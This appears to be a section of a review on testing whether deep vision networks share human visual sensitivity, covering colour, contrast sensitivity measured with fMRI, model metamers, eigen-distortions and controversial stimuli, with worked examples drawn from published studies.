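Vila-Tomás and colleagues complain that Brain-Score leaves out most of the basic spatial and colour properties of early vision, and that critics such as Bowers also concentrate on higher-level vision. Brain-Score, for example, uses grey rendered objects for V4 and IT, although many V4 neurons are tuned to colour. Because the objects are grey, a network's score on them would stay the same if every first-layer filter whose red, green and blue weights cancel were set to zero.

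Predicting responses to photographs is not enough to test for shared colour sensitivity, because colour in photographs varies together with shape, texture and the kind of object. A network could predict a colour-tuned neuron's responses by recognising strawberries. To measure how much colour contributes, one could predict V4 responses to colour photographs from two networks of the same design, one that receives the photographs in colour and one trained and tested in grey. If the grey network predicts a neuron equally well, that neuron gives no evidence about colour processing. For the remaining neurons, one could then keep the fitted weights and predict responses to red-green gratings, where recognising objects cannot help.

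Researchers have studied spatial frequency somewhat more. In *Comparing CNNs and the brain*, Claman (2022) varied how steeply the energy in images falls from coarse to fine patterns and measured the responses of AlexNet and VGG16. Most layers responded most strongly when the fall was about as steep as in natural images, but some early layers responded most strongly to images with more fine detail. Claman also shuffled the pixels of images at random. Early layers responded more to the shuffled images, and late layers responded more to the intact ones. These trends qualitatively match findings from the visual cortex.

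In *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021) found a clear difference in how noise disrupts object recognition in ordinary networks and in people. White noise, which varies independently from pixel to pixel and so contains a lot of fine detail, disrupted the networks unusually strongly, while coarser, smoother noise disrupted them less. Training on noisy images brought the networks closer to human behaviour and to human fMRI responses. This is stronger evidence than a benchmark score because the team changed a specific property of the images and then a specific part of the training. The improvement could still come from a general tolerance of noise rather than from human-like frequency tuning.

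### A contrast sensitivity function for each place in the cortex

A more direct comparison has become possible since Roelofzen, Daghlian and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling neural contrast sensitivity functions in human visual cortex*, measured contrast sensitivity with fMRI. Five people lay in a scanner and watched luminance gratings at six frequencies from 0.5 to 18 cycles per degree, with contrasts from 0.25% to 80%. For every small patch of visual cortex, the team fitted a sensitivity curve

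log S(f) = log S_max − k² (log f − log f_max)²

where S_max is the highest sensitivity, f_max the frequency at which it occurs and k the steepness of the fall. A second formula described how the fMRI response to a contrast c grows from nothing to its maximum:

R(c) = a c^q / (c^q + Q^q)

The response reaches half its maximum, a, when the contrast c equals Q, which depends on the sensitivity at that frequency. The exponent q sets how sharply the response rises. The fitted curves therefore describe which contrasts activate a patch of cortex, not detection thresholds, and the team notes that neural and perceptual sensitivity may differ.

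In V1, the peak frequency was highest near the centre of gaze and fell with distance from it in all five participants. It also fell from V1 to areas further along the visual hierarchy. Blur from the lens cannot explain the drop between areas, because areas that represent the same part of the visual field receive the same image.

The low-frequency side of these curves needs more caution because the team fitted k only above the peak frequency. Below the peak they fixed it at 0.68, so sensitivity at a quarter of the peak frequency is always 68% of its maximum, whatever the recordings contain. The band-pass shape is built into the model and is therefore not evidence that a network with the same shape resembles the visual cortex. The gratings also varied only in luminance, so the recordings cannot test how sensitivity differs between luminance and colour.

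The measurements do imply that if a network resembles the visual cortex, its later layers should prefer coarser gratings than its early ones. Researchers could test this by fitting the same curves to a network's channels, but the test would be easy to pass. Many networks shrink their maps from layer to layer, which removes fine detail even before training, so researchers would need to compare the trained network with an untrained copy.

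The change with distance from the centre of gaze is harder for a network to match. A convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere, so apart from effects at the borders, its preferred frequency is the same across the whole image. Linear prediction can hide this mismatch because the experimenter fits separate weights for each neuron. The fit can use fine features for neurons near the centre of gaze and coarse ones for neurons further out. The network would then score well for a property that only the fitted weights have.

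## Images built to expose differences between networks and people

Most comparisons between networks and people use photographs or pictures of objects, on which very different systems can agree. If two networks each name 99% of the photographs in a test set correctly, both must be right on at least 98% of them, however differently they work. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, imagine a network that separates pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the image, because owners often photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with larger cameras. It would sort such photographs as people do without using any feature of the animals. Researchers have therefore developed ways to compute images that reveal these differences.

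### Different images with the same response

Metamers are physically different stimuli to which a system responds identically. Suppose a system receives only luma, Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B. A grey of (100, 100, 100) has a luma of 100. A reddish colour of (150, 74.5, 100) has a luma of 44.9 + 43.7 + 11.4, which is also 100. The system cannot tell the two apart, but a person easily can. One such pair reveals a difference between the system and a person that no number of grey photographs would show. People have metamers too. A mixture of red and green light can match a yellow light of a single wavelength, because both produce the same cone responses.

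A program has to search for a deep network's metamers. It starts from another image and changes the pixel values step by step so that the network's response moves towards its response to the original. The resulting metamer keeps the features of the starting image that don't affect the response. Suppose the search for the luma system starts at (150, 20, 100), which has a luma of 68. The shortest route to a luma of 100 changes red, green and blue in proportion to their weights and ends near (171, 62, 108). This colour matches the grey in luma but is still reddish, because the search only has to match luma.

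Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, applied this method to networks for vision and hearing. They started from random noise and reduced

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

where A is the list of activations that a photograph produces in one layer, A′ is the list for the new image, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a list treated as a vector. Each search took 24,000 steps. The team kept an image only if its activations matched the photograph's far better than chance and the network gave both the same label. In these networks, each layer depends only on the layers before it, so a close match in one layer carries over to all later ones.

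About 20 people took part in each experiment. They saw an image for 300 milliseconds, followed by noise, and chose one of 16 categories. A metamer only had to look like the same kind of object as the one in the photograph. The team did not require it to look identical to the photograph, since a network trained only to name objects may ignore details that people use for other purposes.

Metamers from early layers closely resembled the original photographs. In all ten standard networks, people were worse at recognising metamers from later layers, and their accuracy came close to chance (6%) for the last ones, where many metamers looked like noise. The decline occurred even in the five networks trained on larger datasets, and in some of the others that were then at or near the top of a ranking of models by how well they predicted brain responses. It also occurred in two networks trained to recognise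 spoken words.

Other networks also mostly failed to recognise the late-layer metamers of an ordinary ResNet-50. Across 219 layers from many networks, people tended to recognise the metamers that other networks recognised. Much of the mismatch is therefore specific to each network rather than a general difference between networks and people.

### Changes that made metamers easier to recognise

Feather and colleagues also varied the training and design of the networks:

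| Change | Effect on people's recognition of metamers |
|---|---|
| Training without labels | Still near chance for the last layers |
| Training on photographs in artistic styles | No improvement |
| Training with random disturbances | Much less benefit than adversarial training |
| Adversarial training | Clear improvement, but late-layer metamers remained harder than photographs |
| Blurring before each reduction in resolution | Large improvement in middle layers, little in the last ones |

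Training on artistic styles makes a network rely more on shape, but does not necessarily make its metamers easier for people to recognise. Adversarial training did make them easier to recognise, but greater robustness to adversarial attack does not fully explain the improvement. Among 25 networks trained this way, the correlation between robustness and metamer recognition was only 0.31 and not statistically significant.

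The effect of blurring is the most relevant to spatial frequency. Suppose a row of pixels has the values 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and a network halves its resolution by keeping every second value. The result is 1, 1, 1, the same as for a uniformly bright row. This error, called aliasing, makes the finest stripes and a bright surface metamers. If the network first averages neighbouring values, the stripes become 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, which matches a medium grey. People also see stripes as medium grey when they are too fine to distinguish. The eye's lens similarly blurs the image before the cones sample it.

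The team compared this blurring version of AlexNet with one whose first stage imitates neurons in V1. The two were about equally robust to adversarial changes, but people recognised the blurring network's metamers substantially better. The V1-like stage comes from the family of designs that had best predicted V1 recordings, so neither robustness nor a brain-like first stage guarantees human-like metamers.

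Passing the test proves little on its own. Feather and colleagues point out that a network that outputs its input unchanged would pass, because its only metamer is the photograph itself. The same kind of network also produced human-like hue cancellation curves.

### The most and least visible changes

Metamers show what a network ignores completely, and a related method measures partial differences in sensitivity. *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (Berardino, Ballé and colleagues, 2017) used a model to predict which small changes to a photograph would be easiest and hardest to see, then measured how well people saw them.

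The calculation uses the model's Jacobian, G, which lists how much each response changes with each pixel. If every response carries the same amount of random noise, the matrix GᵀG describes how detectable any small change is. Its eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the most visible change, and the one with the smallest is the least visible. The predicted threshold for an eigenvector is proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is its eigenvalue.

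Suppose a model's response rises by 10 units per unit of contrast for a coarse pattern and by 1 unit for a fine one. The eigenvalues are 100 and 1, so the model predicts a threshold ten times higher for the fine pattern. If people detect the coarse pattern at a contrast of 0.005 and the fine one at 0.05, the prediction is correct.

Berardino and colleagues scored each model by the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two human thresholds, averaged over people and photographs. A tenfold ratio gives a score of ln(10), or 2.3. A model whose two changes are equally visible to people scores 0, and one that gets the order wrong scores below 0. The score tests whether the model finds changes that differ greatly in visibility, but not whether it predicts the size of the difference.

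Ten people viewed six photographs with changes calculated from different layers of VGG16. In each trial, they saw the original and an altered version and chose the more distorted one. The early layers predicted human sensitivity better than the deep ones. With deeper layers, the changes predicted to be most visible became easier for people to see, but the changes predicted to be least visible generally did too.

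The team then compared three models fitted to the same human ratings of distorted images. The first was a four-layer convolutional network with 436,908 adjustable values. The second combined the layers of VGG16 using 13 fitted weights. The third, with only 12 adjustable values, imitated the relay station between the retina and the cortex by applying centre-surround filters and adjusting their output for local brightness and contrast. On ratings not used for fitting, the models' correlations with human judgements were 0.86, 0.84 and 0.82 respectively.

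The models ranked differently when 19 people judged the calculated distortions. The relay-station model predicted their sensitivity substantially better than the other two models or any layer of VGG16. A reduced version that adjusted only for local brightness also did better than both networks, although its correlation on the ratings was just 0.74. Having few fitted values cannot fully explain this success, because the VGG16 model had only 13. Built-in knowledge of early vision probably helped, as Berardino and colleagues conclude. All the test images varied only in luminance, so the result does not extend to colour.

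Testing only the most and least visible changes can miss differences between models. In *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions*, Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024) therefore chose a pair of changes whose predicted relative visibility differs most across several models. They applied the method to the relay-station model and its reduced versions. By eye, the full model and the simplest version seemed closest to human vision, whereas Berardino and colleagues had measured a closer match for versions with more components. Measuring human thresholds for the new distortions would show whether the ranking depends on which changes people are shown.

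### Images on which two networks disagree

Golan and colleagues pit networks directly against each other. They compute controversial stimuli, images that two networks classify differently with high confidence. For an image that network A should classify as a 3 and network B as a 7, the score to maximise is

c = min { p_A(3), 1 − p_A(7), p_B(7), 1 − p_B(3) }

Here p_A(3) is the probability that network A assigns to the image containing a 3. Suppose A assigns 0.9 to a 3 and 0.1 to a 7, while B assigns 0.2 to a 3 and 0.8 to a 7. The score is 0.8, above the 0.75 the team required. If both networks assigned 0.9 to a 3 and 0.1 to a 7, the score would be 0.1. A person's judgment contradicts B if they see a 3, and both networks if they see neither digit.

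In the first experiment, 30 people judged 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary handwritten digits. For each image, they rated how likely each digit from 0 to 9 was to be present, so they could rate all ten as unlikely. Images designed to make two ordinary classifiers disagree usually looked meaningless to people. A generative model predicted the human ratings best.

The second experiment had 60 participants and used the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The best model combined ordinary training with a generative goal. It had the same architecture as one of the ordinary classifiers, so architecture cannot explain its better result, but it also differed in refining its internal representation of each image before answering. On the controversial images alone, it was not significantly better than networks with adversarial training.

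No model in either experiment predicted a person's ratings as well as the average of other people's ratings did. The models' rankings also changed with the images. On ordinary digits, the ordinary classifiers predicted human ratings better than the generative model did. A model that worked like human vision should do well on both kinds of image.

### Keeping the images closer to photographs

One objection is that these searches produce images unlike anything a camera would record, so a network's answers to them may reveal little about how it handles photographs. Golan and colleagues reply that a flexible network can learn to label familiar images correctly in many ways, and unfamiliar images are needed to find out which way it learned. Their argument is reasonable if the aim is to identify a mechanism, but less convincing if people see no object in the image, because ordinary classifiers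 have to choose a label even when none fits.

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by searching only among images that a picture generator trained on ImageNet could produce. They made 1,008 images on which pairs of adversarially trained networks disagreed. The images did not always look natural, but people mostly agreed on which of the two categories each showed.

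Four networks matched people's choices on 48.6% to 51.3% of the images designed to make them disagree with another network. The majority vote of other people matched 85.0% to 86.8%. Each image had two possible answers and the two networks gave opposite ones, so every human choice agreed with exactly one of them, and the average across the four networks had to be 50%. One network could still have scored well above 50% if others had scored lower, but none did. Reznik and colleagues' simulations show that a network with human-like category boundaries could have reached about 86%.

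Seventeen other robust networks that had no part in making the images give a fairer estimate of the general mismatch. On average, they agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks that were more robust did not agree with people noticeably more often. Adversarial training can therefore make metamers easier to recognise without making a network categorise images as people do.

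### How the search affects the result

The images also depend on how the program searches. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) compared three kinds of search in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* The plain version only matched the network's activity. Another also favoured smooth, natural-looking images, and with it even ordinary networks could appear fairly human-like. The third favoured images that looked as different as possible from the original, and even adversarially trained networks then appeared to share almost nothing with human vision. The choice of starting image had little effect on the measured agreement.

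In the plain version, people chose whether a metamer looked more like the original photograph or the noise the search started from. People chose the photograph 93% to 99.5% of the time for metamers from three adversarially trained ImageNet networks, compared with 0% to 5% for those from ordinary networks. This test is easier than naming the object, because a trace of the photograph may be enough to make the choice.

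Other ways of generating the images also change the result. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a gradient-free search to find images whose late-layer responses in ordinary networks were equivalent to those for a photograph. These images differed more from the photograph than metamers did, yet other networks recognised them far more accurately. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that matching several networks at once can produce recognisable late-layer metamers. This supports Feather and colleagues' conclusion that much of what each network is insensitive to is specific to that network.

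A single unrecognisable metamer shows that a network ignores something people need for recognition, regardless of how the search found it. But the percentage of metamers that people recognise depends on which ones the search tends to find, so comparing networks by that percentage is fair only if the search works similarly for all of them. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to guarantee.

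A person may also have metamers that nobody else shares, but computing them would require detailed access to that person's brain. Feather and colleagues reply that changes in training and design made the networks' metamers less specific to each network, so a recognition system need not have so many unshared metamers, though this does not show how many a person has.

### Locating the difference

A failed test does not show which operation in the network caused the failure. Metamers narrow the search, because the layer at which people stop recognising them is roughly where the network has discarded information people need. But each layer depends on all the layers before it, so the cause may lie earlier. The blurring experiment went further by changing one suspected cause, after which recognition improved.

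Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026), in *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, fitted 80 networks from 15 design families to fMRI responses from V1 and human V4. They then computed metamers, images altered in ways that left one family's predicted brain responses almost unchanged. The metamers changed the predictions of their own family by 0.087 on average and those of other families by 0.413, on a scale where 1 is the average squared difference between a network's predictions for two unrelated photographs. Networks fitted to the same brain responses can therefore differ in which image changes they predict will have little effect on those responses. Showing these images to people in a scanner would test which predictions are right.

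Colour has received less attention. Feather and colleagues' recognition test can miss colour errors, because a green metamer of a red car still counts as a car. Saini and colleagues tested their image-difference measure with coloured gratings. Weighting early features by their effect on the encoder's output made the measure less sensitive to fine colour patterns, so some of its human-like sensitivity comes from the encoder rather than the added chroma blur. Without the blur, the measure was still too sensitive to the finest colour patterns, and its luminance sensitivity peaked at a lower frequency than people's. In a small study of image pairs on which different measures disagreed, it matched the majority of ten people in 24 of 28 decided trials, compared with 14 of 26 for an older measure.

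A more direct test of colour would keep a photograph's luminance fixed and search for the largest colour change that leaves a chosen layer's activity the same. If the layer shared human sensitivity, the search should find only fine colour patterns that people cannot see. A broad red-green change that people noticed but that left the layer's activity the same would be evidence against shared sensitivity. The reverse search would look for colour patterns that change the layer's activity but are too fine for people to see. Both searches would need the usual controls, which are a luminance calibration for each observer and an untrained copy of the network.
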